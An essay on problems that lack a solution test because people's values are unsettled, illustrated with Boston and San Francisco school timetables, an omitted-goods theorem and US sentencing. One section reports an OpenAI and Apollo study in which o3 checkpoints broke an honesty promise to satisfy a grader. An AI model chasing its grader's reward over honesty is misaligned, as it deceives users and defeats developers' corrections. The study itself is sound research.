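Simon's case is strongest when the facts are unknown or the problem takes too much computation. The architect in his example builds models to learn how the house will look, and his robot revises its picture of its surroundings as new information comes in. Better knowledge or a faster machine helps in such cases, and events show where an estimate was wrong. He offers much less help when people have not decided what they want. He mentions "decisions to sacrifice certain criteria in favor of others" but does not explain how anyone should make them.

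Rittel and Webber's argument is strongest when applied to those decisions. They wrote that in a pluralistic society "there is no objective definition of equity", and traffic data can't supply one. Their argument is weakest on questions of fact. In the Institute for Futures Studies' *The wicked, wicked problems*, the philosophers Gustaf Arrhenius and Joe Roussos object that Rittel and Webber disregarded what social science can find out about the causes of social problems and the effects of policies. They point to Esther Duflo and Abhijit Banerjee, who shared the 2019 Nobel prize in economics for using field experiments to study how to reduce poverty. Such an experiment can show how many more days a year children attend school when their parents receive a grant, but not whether those days are worth more than the clinic the same money would have paid for.

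An ill-defined problem is *value-dependent* when people have not settled what they want. Facts and computation alone cannot provide a test for its solution, because the test depends on what people think matters. One way to tell whether a problem is of this kind is to imagine an oracle that instantly answers every factual question and completes any calculation. The oracle would give a chess player a test for the best move, but a city with perfect forecasts for every possible route would still have to choose which outcome it preferred.

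The oracle could also report what every resident wants, since that is a fact too. Sometimes this would be enough, for example if everyone wanted the same route. But normally some residents would want incompatible things and others would be undecided, so the city would still have to decide how much each person's wishes should count.

People can set a test for a value-dependent problem, at least for a while. How much a driver may drink depends on how much danger to other people is acceptable for the sake of a drink with dinner, which no fact determines. Once lawmakers have fixed a limit, a machine can check a blood sample against it. In 2014 Scotland lowered its limit from 80 to 50 milligrams of alcohol per 100 millilitres of blood, while England kept 80, although both had access to the same research on accidents.

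### Five hard problems, sorted

The five problems below lack an agreed test for different reasons, though all are hard and people might call any of them a matter of judgement.

| Problem | Facts unknown | Computation too costly | Wants unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best move in mid-game chess | No | Yes | No |
| Medical diagnosis | Yes | Sometimes | At the edges |
| Choice of treatment | Yes | Sometimes | Yes |
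| Design of a house | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Tax rate | Yes | Sometimes | Yes |

Diagnosis is mostly a matter of fact. A patient with chest pain either has a blocked artery or does not, and a scan may show which. What people want matters when doctors have to set a threshold. American guidelines have counted a reading of 130/80 as high blood pressure since 2017, while European ones start at 140/90. Where to set the threshold depends partly on how many people one is willing to treat to prevent one stroke. A doctor deciding when to stop testing faces a similar question, because someone has to judge how bad a missed illness is compared with a needless biopsy.

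The choice of treatment often depends on what the patient wants, even when the diagnosis is certain. Suppose a woman with throat cancer has a 60% chance of surviving if surgeons remove her voice box, and a 50% chance with radiotherapy, which would spare it. If she values death at 0, life with her voice at 1, and life without it at *v*, surgery scores 0.6 × *v* and radiotherapy scores 0.5, so surgery is better for her only if *v* is above about 0.83. A teacher and a novelist with the same tumour and odds could choose differently without either being misinformed. Better trials would make the percentages more accurate, but *v* would still depend on the patient.

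Designing a house involves all three difficulties. The architect doesn't know how the ground will settle, can't compare every possible plan, and may be working for a couple who disagree about whether the spare room should be a study or a nursery.

Setting the tax rate would be a purely factual problem if a government wanted only to raise as much revenue as possible. Economists would try to estimate the rate that raised the most. But governments usually want other things too. Suppose that taking another £100 from high earners leaves only £80 for poor households, because some of the high earners respond by working less. The transfer is worthwhile only if a pound in a poor household counts for at least 1.25 times as much as a pound in a rich one. Economists can improve the estimate of £80, which would change the threshold, but voters and their representatives must decide whether a poor household's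 pound should count for that much.

### Is "wicked" one kind of problem?

Rittel and Webber's ten properties mix these difficulties together. For example, there is no ultimate test largely because we don't know the future, while there are no true-or-false answers because people's values differ. Critics have long made similar complaints. Peters and Tarpey (2019) surveyed policy experts for *Are wicked problems really so wicked?* and found few if any policy problems that the experts thought had all the properties. Arrhenius and Roussos call the list "a hodgepodge" and say it is so vague that every social problem is wicked on one reading and almost none is on another.

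In *Problematizing 'wickedness'*, Turnbull and Hoppe (2018) reject the concept of wicked problems altogether. They argue that the difficulty comes from the distance between the people dealing with a problem, who may differ in their ideas, interests and institutions. A problem becomes highly intractable only when people keep those distances wide, and officials can often make progress by breaking it into smaller questions with partial answers. In a later workshop paper, *The politicality of problem structuring*, they separate how certain people are of the relevant knowledge from how far they agree on norms and interests, which the term "wicked" combines. A dispute with reliable knowledge and conflicting values is then a different type of problem from one with shared values and poor knowledge. This distinction is close to the one between unknown facts and unsettled wants, but it doesn't separately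 account for how much computation a problem requires.

A more recent scheme gives more weight to complexity. Claudio Lazo, Andrea Kerstens and Angela Greco reviewed 25 earlier classifications and found a recurring distinction between the complexity of a system and the differences among the people involved, according to TNO's *Beyond 'wicked problems'* (2026). *Beyond wickedness in policy problems* (2026), from ANZSOG, a school of government in Australia and New Zealand, illustrates the scheme with the COVID-19 pandemic. It classifies allocating hospital resources as a complex problem with little contestation, and making rules for remote work as a simpler problem with a lot of it.

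The scheme is useful for choosing methods, because a simulation may help with the first problem and negotiation with the second. But it counts differences in knowledge and differences in values as the same kind of divergence, although new evidence can remove differences in knowledge but may not change anyone's values. The hospital example also involves values more than it appears to. Optimising the use of beds requires an objective function, and when beds run short, somebody has to decide whether to give priority to the patients most likely to survive, those with the most years ahead of them, or those who arrived first. A planner who classes this as a problem for analysis risks taming it too early.

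Defenders of the term "wicked" have replied in several ways. *Wicked Problems* replaces the fixed list of ten properties with a wider, more flexible set. This addresses the finding that hardly any problem has all ten, but does little about the complaint that the word is vague. *Interpreting the Distinction between Wicked and Tame Problems through the Cybernetic Concepts of Variety and Constraint* argues that wicked and tame are different types of difficulty, not points on a scale. But it agrees with the critics that the difference lies in how people perceive and respond to a problem, and it drops Rittel and Webber's division between scientific and social problems.

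The reply most relevant to value-dependent problems is *The Wickedness of Rittel and Webber's Dilemmas* (Pesch and Vermaas, 2020). Rittel and Webber had connected wicked problems to three basic dilemmas of planning, which Pesch and Vermaas attribute to the way institutions are currently set up. They conclude that better administrative methods cannot resolve wicked problems, and suggest that officials treat public opposition as a chance to learn. This may be too pessimistic about methods, since an official who knows which part of a dispute is factual can at least commission the right study. But the advice about opposition is sound even for people who don't use the term "wicked". A resident who objects at a freeway hearing may be the first person to mention the footpath that children take to school, which was missing from the engineers' brief because nobody had told them it mattered.

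## When the computed best answer is unacceptable

A program can find the highest-scoring answer to a value-dependent problem, make no mistake on the way, and still produce something that the people affected won't accept. Imagine a school district choosing among three timetables. Schedule A saves $5 million a year on buses and disrupts the routines of 40% of households. Schedule B saves $3 million and disrupts 15%. Schedule C is the present timetable, which saves nothing and disrupts nobody. The program scores each of them in millions of dollars:

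score = savings − w × percentage of households disrupted

The trade-off weight w is the amount, in millions of dollars a year, that the district would give up to spare one more percent of households. Three values of w give three different winners:

| Schedule | w = 0.05 | w = 0.1 | w = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1 | −5 |
| B | 2.25 | 1.5 | −0.75 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Optimum | A | B | C |

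The arithmetic is right in every column. Schedule A is best when w is below 0.08, B when it is between 0.08 and 0.2, and C when it is above 0.2. If the district has 50,000 households, one percent is 500, so A is best if sparing a household is worth less than $160 a year, and C is best if it is worth more than $400. Officials may find these dollar amounts easier to argue about than w.

### Boston's bus routes and school hours

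Boston faced a choice of this kind in 2017. Its schools started at roughly 7:30, 8:30 or 9:30 so that one bus could serve several schools each morning. The earliest starts fell mainly on high school students, although teenagers learn better when they can sleep later, and schools in richer, whiter neighbourhoods tended to have better hours. The district had last reorganised its hours in 1990. *Defining Equity in Algorithmic Change*, by the law professor Ellen Goodman in The Regulatory Review, reports that the district was spending $120 million a year, more than a tenth of its budget, to bus nearly 30,000 pupils.

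That spring the district held a contest, with $15,000 in prize money, for one program to plan bus routes and another to set school hours. Dimitris Bertsimas, a professor of operations research at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), and his doctoral students Arthur Delarue and Sébastien Martin won both parts.

The routing program takes the school hours as given and looks for a cheap way to get every pupil to school on time. It splits the task into smaller problems, solves those and combines the solutions (Bertsimas, Delarue and Martin, 2019, *Optimizing schools' start time and bus routes*). Boston adopted the new routes, took 50 buses off the road and saved about $5 million a year without making the service worse.

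School hours are harder to set, because the cost of one school's hours depends on the hours of the others. A bus that unloads at 7:20 can serve a second school that starts at 8:30, but not one that starts at 7:30. The team therefore built a quick way to estimate how many buses any timetable would need, then used a local search, which repeatedly makes small changes to a timetable and keeps those that improve it. There were about 10¹²⁰ possible timetables, and a run of the search took about half an hour.

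The district decided what counted as an improvement. After consulting families, it asked for more high school students to start after 8 a.m., fewer elementary students to finish after 4 p.m., provision for students with special needs, lower costs, and popular hours to be divided more equally among racial groups. It had also considered "minimizing overall change in the system", according to The Regulatory Review, but officials told the School Committee that other goals had taken priority.

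The plan did extremely well by the district's measures. The share of secondary students starting after 8 a.m. would rise from 27% to 94%, and the share of elementary students finishing after 4 p.m. would fall from 33% to 15%. Under the existing schedule, start times between 8 and 9 a.m. were the most common only among white students, 39% of whom had them. The plan would give those start times to about 54% of students in every major racial group. Sparks (2019), in *Less Costly, More Equitable Bus Routes Possible, But Lack Political Will*, put the expected savings at $20 million a year.

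The School Committee approved the plan unanimously on 6 December 2017, and families learned the next day how it would affect their schools. The plan would change the hours of 84% of the city's 125 schools and move 17 elementary schools by two hours or more, according to Boston.com's *5 questions about Boston’s plan to change school start times, answered*. Some would start at 7:15 instead of 9:30. An online petition against the plan soon had nearly 9,000 signatures, and parents brought signs such as "Families over algorithms" and "Students are not widgets" to a School Committee meeting. On 22 December the superintendent, Tommy Chang, withdrew the new hours. He said in a statement published by WHDH, a local television station, that they had caused "a more significant disruption to family schedules than we intended".

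Most of the objections were practical. A school day that begins at 7:15 ends in the early afternoon, and someone then has to look after a small child. One parent pointed out that after-school care for two children at a local YMCA already cost more than $700 a month for care starting at 3:25. Families with children at different schools faced up to three bus schedules, and some older students would finish too late for their jobs. The Boston branch of the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, and other groups wrote that parents of colour were more likely to have low-wage jobs, and so were less able to arrange their work around a school day ending at 1:15 or 1:55.

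Joichi Ito, who then directed the MIT Media Lab, helped write a newspaper article against the plan but later came to believe that it was better for most people, and that parents would have agreed if they had understood its aims. He recalls in *What the Boston school bus schedule can teach us about AI* that the team showed him a photograph of the protesting parents. Nearly all were white, in a school system where white families made up about 15%. The photograph is a good reason not to assume that the protesters represented the whole district, and families who benefited from the plan had little reason to turn up. But the NAACP objected on behalf of families whom the plan was supposed to help, so the opposition didn't come only from richer parents defending their good hours.

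Boston kept the routes but dropped the timetable, even though the same team wrote both programs, so a general distrust of algorithms doesn't explain much either. The routes provided the same service for less money without changing school hours, so few people had reason to object. The timetable gave some families better hours by giving others worse ones. "The algorithm is not able to make a political decision," Martin said in the article by Sparks, adding that it could only show the trade-offs.

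### San Francisco's thousands of good timetables

Delarue and Martin tried again in San Francisco, this time with Zhen Lian, now at Yale. A 2019 California law barred middle schools from starting before 8:00 and high schools before 8:30. The district had until autumn 2022 to comply, and its schools had as many as 18 different start times. In December 2020 its chief of operations asked Delarue for help, according to UVA Darden, the business school where he now teaches.

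The researchers narrowed the possible timetables to a few thousand that the district could afford, rather than looking for a single best one. They used a simpler estimate of bus costs, which let their program produce a timetable in tens of seconds. Then they built a tool in a Google spreadsheet that let officials tick boxes for various constraints, look at the best timetables that met them, notice something wrong and try again. Officials could see how a choice affected transport costs, community preferences and existing routines, according to INFORMS's *New Analytics Breakthrough Shows U.S. Schools Can Adopt Later Start Times* (2025), a press release from a professional association for operations research. Boston had left out disruption to routines.

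*Algorithmic Precision and Human Decision* (Delarue, Lian and Martin, 2026) gives the full account and explains the approach with a simple model of two teams. Only the officials know what the district needs, and only the researchers can compute a timetable. If every new objection has to go back to the researchers, each team spends much of its time waiting for the other. In the model, reducing this dependence helps more than making either team faster.

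By April 2021 the district had settled on start times of 7:50, 8:40 and 9:30 for its 133 schools, and these took effect that autumn. Many neighbouring elementary schools now finished at the same time, so that their teachers could train together. The district saved nearly $5.5 million a year.

Delarue and colleagues cite a 2022 survey of about 27,000 parents and staff, and INFORMS reports that a majority approved of the changes. *Surprise?* (2023), a student's analysis from Georgia Tech, found more mixed results. It covers 6,304 responses, with an average satisfaction of 3.26 on a scale from 1 (very unsatisfied) to 5 (very satisfied), where 3 is neutral. (The larger figure may count everyone who received the survey. The response rate would then be about 23%, within the range of 10% to almost 50% that the analysis gives for most schools.) Parents who got their first choice averaged 4.09, those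 who got their second 2.73, and those who got their third 1.84. People seem to have judged the timetable largely by how it affected them, so the survey is weak evidence that they approved of how the district chose it.

San Francisco and Boston differed in too many ways for us to conclude that San Francisco succeeded because its officials could explore the options. California's law had ruled out leaving everything alone. San Francisco's pupils were also learning online when the district made its choice, so their families had less of a routine to lose. Neither city tried the other's procedure. The comparison does cast some doubt on one popular explanation, that Boston gave too little warning, because Boston's families had nine months' notice and San Francisco's had about half that.

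The tool also limited the say of the families affected, who did not use it themselves. The researchers had already removed the timetables whose bus costs were too high, so the officials using the spreadsheet could not ask whether a very popular timetable might be worth a few million dollars more.

Still, the method has an advantage that doesn't depend on the survey. Officials did not have to choose a value for w before they saw any timetables. Someone who can't put a number on disruption can often tell which of two timetables is worse, and may discover what they care about by comparing them. This also helps with Rittel and Webber's worry about taming a wicked problem too early, because officials can still revise the objective while they compare timetables.

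### Why people reject an optimum

The objections in Boston were of several kinds, and they call for different remedies.

Some came from a value that the objective function left out. Boston gave no weight to stability. In the invented example, this is like setting w to zero, so that A wins however many households it disrupts. A missing value is easy to add once someone has named it, but people often don't mention things they have never had to defend. A family with a settled routine may not think of it as a goal until someone announces a 7:15 start.

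A poor proxy can cause similar harm even when everyone agrees on the value. The district wanted young children to get home at a sensible hour, and it measured this by the number who finished after 4 p.m. A school that finishes at 1:15 scores the same on that measure as one that finishes at 3:30, so the measure doesn't stop a program designed to also reduce bus costs from choosing the earlier time. Ito notes that the team could have added constraints to prevent some of the extreme cases.

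People may also accept the total but object to how the plan divides it. The Regulatory Review notes that "equity" could have meant giving each group an equal share of the early starts, spreading the disruption equally, or considering which families most needed a particular hour. The plan did very well on the first meaning. The NAACP's complaint was closer to the third, because some parents could lose their jobs over a two-hour shift that would only annoy parents with flexible work.

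A fourth kind of objection is to objective functions that put a price on something people regard as a right. Suppose a bus with a wheelchair lift costs $90,000 a year and carries four pupils. If the program subtracts a fixed amount for each pupil left without transport, it will drop the bus once the saving is large enough. But American law generally entitles disabled pupils to the transport they need to attend school, whatever it costs. A programmer can respect this by requiring every timetable to include the bus. Boston's routing program took account of pupils who needed wheelchair access or collection from home. Michelle Wu, then president of the city council, asked for a similar fixed limit when she said that no school's start time should have to move by more than an hour from one year to the next.

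Other people objected to having no real part in the process. The district reached about 10,000 people through 17 meetings and other means. But few parents understood that starting high schools later would mean starting younger children earlier, according to The Boston Globe's *Computers can solve your problem. You may not like the answer* (2018). The Boston Education Justice Alliance, a group of parents and students, complained in the Bay State Banner that nobody had asked parents about earlier elementary hours or let them comment on what went into the algorithm.

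It's hard to tell how much this last objection mattered by itself, because people who dislike a result have a motive to criticise how officials reached it. In The Regulatory Review's *Smart Algorithmic Change Requires a Collaborative Political Process*, Goodman suggests that letting families try the model might have helped, but acknowledges that too many might have found the change unacceptable however well the district explained it.

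### Wiener's warning and a theorem about omitted goods

The mathematician Norbert Wiener had described the danger of a badly chosen objective decades earlier. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), he compared automatic machines to the magic in old stories, which grants wishes literally. In "The Monkey's Paw", a man wishes for £200 and receives it as compensation after factory machinery kills his son. Wiener's own example was a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity. It could bankrupt its owner with unsellable bottles before he learned that he should have stopped production six months earlier.

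Wiener's warning applied to machines that act too fast and too irrevocably for anyone to intervene. He argued that people need to make sure beforehand that such a machine's goal is "the purpose which we really desire" and not an imitation of it. Boston was able to intervene, because the superintendent withdrew the timetable nine months before it was due to start. Wiener also wrote as if "we" had one purpose and might fail to state it properly, but Boston's families had conflicting purposes.

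*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves a theorem that captures part of this worry. In its model, a person cares about several goods, but a robot's objective includes only some of them. In the paper's example, the designer of a content recommendation website cares about advertising revenue, the quality of users' engagement, content diversity and community well-being. The true value is the sum of the four. Because these goods compete for users' limited attention and limited space on the page, the example caps the sum of their squares at 100.

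Suppose the objective mentions only revenue and engagement, which both start at 2, while diversity and well-being both start at 6. One path the system could take is this:

| Stage | Revenue and engagement, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Score under the objective | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 6 | 4 | 16 |
| Midway | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Later | 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| End | 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

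The score keeps rising, while the true value rises at first and then falls below where it began, so a designer who checked only at the midpoint would have seen an improvement.

In this version the omitted goods cannot fall below zero, which limits the loss. The theorem covers goods that can fall much further. For any level of true value, however bad, a system that fully optimises its objective will end up below that level if one of the omitted goods can fall far enough.

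The proof starts from the highest-scoring achievable state at or above the chosen level. Taking a little away from a good that the objective omits, and spending the freed resources on a good that it mentions, raises the score because the objective doesn't count the loss. The new state therefore scores higher than any state at or above the chosen level, so a system that reaches the highest possible score must end below that level.

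The result assumes that more of each good is always better and that the goods compete for limited resources, so that gaining a lot of one eventually means losing some of another. It also assumes that such trades stop being worthwhile at some point. These conditions seem realistic for many problems. The condition that an omitted good can fall very far is less general, since a timetable can disrupt at most every household in the city. The theorem also assumes that the objective never changes. Finally, it assumes a single true value, so it doesn't cover disagreement over what that value is.

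Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give two remedies. If the system can hold every omitted good at its present level, any gain in the score is a real gain, though it is hard to protect goods that nobody has listed. Otherwise, the person can keep revising the objective so that it always includes the goods that matter most at the time. They prove that this leads to steady improvement, up to a point, if the system wastes nothing and changes the world slowly compared with how often the person can revise the objective. Wiener had a similar concern about machines that act too fast. San Francisco's officials had plenty of time to revise because they tested timetables on a spreadsheet before any bus changed its route.

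### Models that learn to please the grader

Boston's program optimised the objective people gave it. A language model trained by reinforcement learning may instead learn to pursue its reward, regardless of what its users or developers want. This is difficult to detect because a model pursuing reward and a model trying to do what people want will behave identically as long as the automatic grader that scores their answers rewards what people want.

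In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, tested whether a model follows what its grader rewards or what OpenAI's leadership prefers. They generated thousands of artificial documents, such as memos, news articles and academic papers, and trained two copies of the same model on opposite versions. In one version, the grader rewarded finishing the task and the leadership preferred honesty. In the other, these preferences were reversed. Each copy then had to choose between keeping an explicit promise to be honest and breaking it to complete a coding task.

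They used versions of o3, an OpenAI model from 2025, saved at different stages of a training run that included no safety training. A late version broke the promise 87% of the time when the documents said that the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9% of the time when they said that it rewarded honesty. An earlier version broke it 40% and 24% of the time in the same two cases, so the gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78. Across 14 coding tests, later versions were also more likely to follow the grader's supposed style preferences, such as single or double quotation marks, over those of users or the leadership.

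These results don't show that the released o3 behaves this way, since the versions tested had no safety training. The tests were mostly about coding, and the strength of the trend varied among them. The documents may also have had side effects. Both copies of the earlier version broke the promise less often than that version had before reading any documents, perhaps because so much of the material was about honesty. As a check on the method, the researchers deliberately trained models to please users, the leadership or the grader, and the method identified the right one on a set of short programming tasks.

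The finding matters for whether revising the objective will work. If a city's timetable turns out badly, the city can correct the objective and run the program again. Højmark and colleagues point out that if a model has learned to aim for a high score, a correction may only change its prediction of what the grader will reward. Its behaviour may then look better in the cases the grader checks, with no assurance about the cases it misses.

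### Was the objective merely incomplete?

An engineer could reply that a rejected optimum is no argument against optimisation. If families refuse the best timetable, the objective must have left out or wrongly weighed something they care about, and they will accept the new optimum once that is corrected. The newspaper article that Ito helped to write made a similar argument, under a headline against blaming the algorithm for doing what school officials had asked.

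This reply is right when a value is missing or a proxy is poor, and a programmer can write rights into the problem as fixed requirements. It's also impossible to refute in one sense, because whatever timetable a city finally accepts, someone can write an objective function that ranks it first. For example, the function could give 1 point to the timetable that the School Committee chooses and 0 to all the others. But this function doesn't help a committee that is still choosing.

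The weights help only if they are available before the decision, and often they aren't. The researchers in San Francisco told UVA Darden that officials faced competing objectives that were "not even well-defined, let alone prioritized". The officials could complete the objective only by deciding what they wanted, which was the difficult part.

Completing the objective is even harder when several people have a say. Suppose three officials choose among the invented schedules. Two would set w at 0.05 and the third at 0.25. If they vote, A wins by two to one. If they average their weights, w is about 0.117 and B wins. Each official has a complete objective and accepts the same forecasts, but they still need a rule for combining their views, and they won't learn which rule is fair from better bus data.

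The objection about process is the most awkward for the engineer, because families may accept a timetable they helped to choose but reject the same one if officials impose it. The engineer could make the objective function more complete by also scoring how the timetable is chosen, but the program could not raise that part of the score by searching longer, and the district would have to ask the families.

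## Why no calculation settles the right criminal sentence

Boston's officials could drop their timetable and keep the old one for another year, but a judge has to pass some sentence on a convicted person, who may lose years of liberty. Courts and lawmakers have tried to make that decision more like a calculation, using averages of past sentences, a numerical grid and software that predicts who will reoffend. These methods have made some sentencing more consistent but have not produced a solution test, mainly because people punish for several reasons, and those reasons can support different sentences for the same offender.

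### Four purposes and one burglar

Suppose that the burglar who stole the laptop and jewellery is 22, that he stole to pay for heroin, and that burglaries in his town have doubled in a year.

A judge who sentences people according to what they deserve considers how much harm the offender did and how far he was to blame. Suppose a man broke into a home but hurt nobody and had no previous convictions. This judge might sentence him to eight months in prison.

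A judge concerned with deterrence might give the burglar two years as a warning to others. Whether the warning would work is a question of fact. Researchers have generally found that the chance of being caught deters people more than the length of the sentence does, so a well-informed judge with the same aim might choose a much shorter term.

To protect the public, a judge needs to know what the offender would do if free. If he would burgle ten homes a year until he gave up heroin, and that is likely to take three years, protecting the public favours three years in prison. A judge who mainly wants to reform him might order drug treatment and no prison, since he could lose his job and flat if he were jailed.

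These figures are invented, but the disagreement doesn't depend on them. If a new medicine cured his addiction overnight, the judges concerned with protection and reform would have little reason to impose any sentence, but the judge concerned with what he deserves would still give him eight months.

English law lists purposes like these without ranking them, and American federal law does much the same. The U.S. Code (2011) requires judges to consider just punishment, deterrence, protection of the public, and training or treatment for the offender. The sentence must be "sufficient, but not greater than necessary" for these purposes, but a sentence that is sufficient for one purpose may be far greater than necessary for another.

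The American criminologist Norval Morris proposed a compromise called limiting retributivism. Desert sets the most and the least an offender may receive, and the other purposes determine where in that range the sentence falls. This is probably close to what many judges do. But someone still has to set the limits, and desert is a better guide to ranking crimes than to fixing the length of sentences. Most people would agree that robbery is worse than burglary and burglary worse than shoplifting. Sentences of 36, 12 and 3 months fit that ranking, and so do sentences of 12, 4 and 1. Philosophers who defend desert have no agreed method for choosing between the two scales.

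### Why past sentences cannot be the test

Experienced judges may already know the right sentences, and a machine could learn them from court records. Hunter and colleagues, in *Ethical Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), compare systems that learn this way to self-driving cars, which learn from billions of past decisions by human drivers. They expect the technology to spread wherever large records of decisions exist. On this view, a sentence would be correct if it matched what judges would give, but that test would work only if judges largely agreed.

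In *Sentence Decisionmaking*, Clancy, Bartolomeo and colleagues (1981) examined how far American federal judges agreed on sentences. Interviewers visited 264 judges in the autumn of 1979, and the main analysis covers 208 of them. Each judge sentenced the same 16 invented offenders, half of them bank robbers and half fraudsters. A card gave seven facts about each case, including the offender's age, criminal record, role in the crime and plea. Judges could combine prison, supervision and a fine as they liked.

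Kahneman (2021) reports in *Bias Is a Big Problem. But So Is ‘Noise’* that two judges picked at random differed by more than three and a half years on average over the same case, where the average prison term was seven years. According to a UChicago News interview with legal scholar Cass Sunstein, the judges agreed unanimously on whether to imprison the offender in only 3 of the 16 cases, and in one case the average term was 8.5 years but the longest was life.

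Clancy and colleagues divided the variation in prison terms by source:

| Source of variation | Share |
|---|---|
| Facts of the case | 45% |
| Some judges being harsher than others overall | 21% |
| Judges reacting differently to the same fact | 23% |
| Other interactions and unexplained differences | 11% |

Judges differed most in how they reacted to the offence itself. Some thought fraud much less serious than bank robbery, and others saw a smaller gap.

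Adding the middle rows shows that consistent differences between judges mattered about as much as the facts of the case. But the table doesn't show which differences were errors. A judge who would give the same man three years on Monday and five on Friday is wrong by their own standards. The survey could not detect this kind of inconsistency, because each judge sentenced each offender only once.

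Other differences came from factual beliefs. Judges who thought the federal system was succeeding at rehabilitation gave longer prison terms on average. If prisons were rehabilitating few people, those judges were mistaken, and research could have corrected them.

Other differences came from the judges' aims. One card described a young man with a long record who had been convicted at trial of a fraud involving less than $1,000. Of the 56 judges who gave their main aim in sentencing him, 24% wanted to deter him, 20% to deter others, 20% to keep him away from the public, 20% to rehabilitate him, and 16% to give him what he deserved. In about half of the 16 cases, judges who wanted to keep the offender away from the public gave the longest terms, and those aiming at rehabilitation usually gave the shortest.

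This evidence is weakened by the fact that the judges named their aims after choosing the sentences, so some may have picked aims that justified their choices. Clancy and colleagues also counted some differences as significant even though chance alone could produce them up to one time in five. However, another analysis of the 264 judges supports the same conclusion. The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Presentencing, Inter-Judge, and Regional Disparity* reports that those who favoured deterrence or keeping offenders away from the public gave sentences at least ten months longer on average. A substantial part of the variation therefore seems to have come from disagreement about values, though nobody can say exactly how much.

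*Noise in judicial decision‐making* (2025), by Andrzej Uhl and Justin Pickett, found disagreement among people with more reason to take care than busy judges reading seven facts from a card. It used a Polish examination for future judges. All 232 candidates received the same court file of over 100 pages and had six and a half hours to write and justify a judgment, knowing that the result would affect their careers. According to the Cambridge Institute of Criminology, 54% gave the offender a suspended prison sentence, 30% community service, 9% immediate prison and 5% a fine. Prison terms ranged from a few months to several years. Inattention is unlikely to explain these differences, though the candidates had little experience and some may have written what they thought the examiners wanted.

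Anyone who wants a machine to learn from past sentences needs to know whether judges differ because they make errors or because they disagree. If all the judges are aiming at the same sentence and err at random, their average will be closer to it than most of their individual sentences. If half think a man should go free and half think he should serve two years, the average is one year, which none of them considers right.

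Judges could all agree on a sentence and still be wrong. The National Academies, which advise the American government on research, distinguish whether the criteria for a sentence are legitimate from whether courts apply them consistently. If courts had always given longer terms to defendants who could not afford a good lawyer, a machine trained on their decisions could do the same with perfect consistency.

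### The American sentencing grid

In 1984 Congress set up the U.S. Sentencing Commission to reduce these differences. One of its members, the law professor Paul Robinson, wanted to derive sentences from principle. His July 1986 draft used formulas that multiplied fourth roots. It won very little support, partly because critics expected different judges to reach different answers with it.

Some people urged the U.S. Sentencing Commission to make giving offenders what they deserved the main purpose of punishment, and others urged it to put crime control first. The Commission explained in its *2001 Federal Sentencing Guidelines* (2001) that it had found this choice unnecessary because either philosophy would lead to similar results in most cases. It started with data on past practice, including 10,000 reports on offenders, and departed from that practice where it saw reason to.

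The first guidelines came out in 1987. A judge finds the base level for the offence, then adds or subtracts levels for facts such as the sum stolen, a weapon, or the offender's role. An offender who accepts responsibility, usually by pleading guilty, gets a reduction. Previous sentences add points that place the offender in one of six criminal history categories. The 43 offence levels and six categories form a grid of 258 boxes, each containing a range in months, or life. *The Federal Sentencing Process* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) calls the grid the anchor for every federal sentence.

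Suppose our burglar had broken into a house on an American military base, where federal law applies, and stolen less than $2,500. The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Burglary of a Residence or a Structure Other than a Residence* (2013) set the starting offense level at 17 for a home burglary and 12 for any other burglary. A loss above $2,500 would have added at least one level. Pleading guilty early could take off three, leaving him at level 14. The range at that level was 15 to 21 months with no criminal record and 37 to 46 months in the highest category of criminal history.

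Once someone has established the facts, the problem is well defined, and two people who follow the instructions correctly will arrive at the same box. But the Commission had to choose the numbers. In November 2023 it took a further two levels off for many offenders with no criminal history. That would put our burglar at level 12, where the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Sentencing Table* (2025) gives 10 to 16 months. The Commission had evidence that such offenders reoffend less often, but the evidence could not show that the reduction should be two levels rather than one or four.

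The Commission also had to make such choices when it drew on past practice. Before the guidelines, more than 40% of federal offenders received no prison sentence, but the Commission calculated its averages only from those who did. It also decided that judges had been too lenient with economic crime, which may well have been right but could not be inferred from the average sentence. Its claim that desert and crime control usually agree is hard to accept in a case like our burglar's, since his addiction may make him both less to blame and more likely to reoffend.

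The guidelines probably made sentencing more uniform. According to the U.S. Sentencing Commission, what researchers knew about the cases explained 30% to 40% of the variation in federal sentences before the guidelines and over 80% under them. Part of the rise came from better records, and a high figure does not show that the sentences were right. The Commission itself had pointed out that giving every offender five years would be perfectly uniform but would destroy any proportion between crime and punishment.

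Many judges disliked the system from the start. *Charting the Influences on the Judicial Mind* (Sisk, Heise and Morriss, 1998) describes how, in 1988, hundreds of federal trial judges suddenly had to rule on whether it was constitutional. According to the U.S. Sentencing Commission, court rulings prevented the system's full use until the Supreme Court upheld it in 1989. In *Fear of Judging* (1998), the law professor Kate Stith and the federal judge José Cabranes argued that the guidelines had replaced judgement with arithmetic and given too much power to prosecutors.

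Some evidence supported the complaint about prosecutors. The grid always gave the same range for the same facts, such as the weight of drugs or the presence of a gun, but lawyers could bargain over which facts to enter. In a mid-1990s survey, probation offices in 43% of the responding districts said that accurate and complete facts supported the guideline calculations in plea agreements only half the time or less.

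The guidelines stopped being binding because of a dispute about who may establish the facts. A jury convicted Freddie Booker of a drug offence on evidence that he had 92.5 grams of crack cocaine, for which the guidelines allowed a sentence of up to 21 years and 10 months. The judge then found that he had probably handled another 566 grams and gave him 30 years. In *United States v. Booker* (2005), the Supreme Court held that mandatory guidelines of this kind violated the right to a jury trial, so it made them advisory. The Court did not decide whether a grid can identify the right sentence.

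Judges must still calculate the guideline range correctly, but they then consider the purposes of sentencing set out in the law and may sentence outside the range, as the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Annotated 2025 Chapter 1* (2025) explains. Judges sentenced 61,678 people under the guidelines in fiscal year 2024. To simplify the rules, the Commission reviewed the 298 adjustments for particular features of an offence, found that courts rarely used some of them, and deleted 26, effective November 2026 (U.S. Sentencing Commission (2026)).

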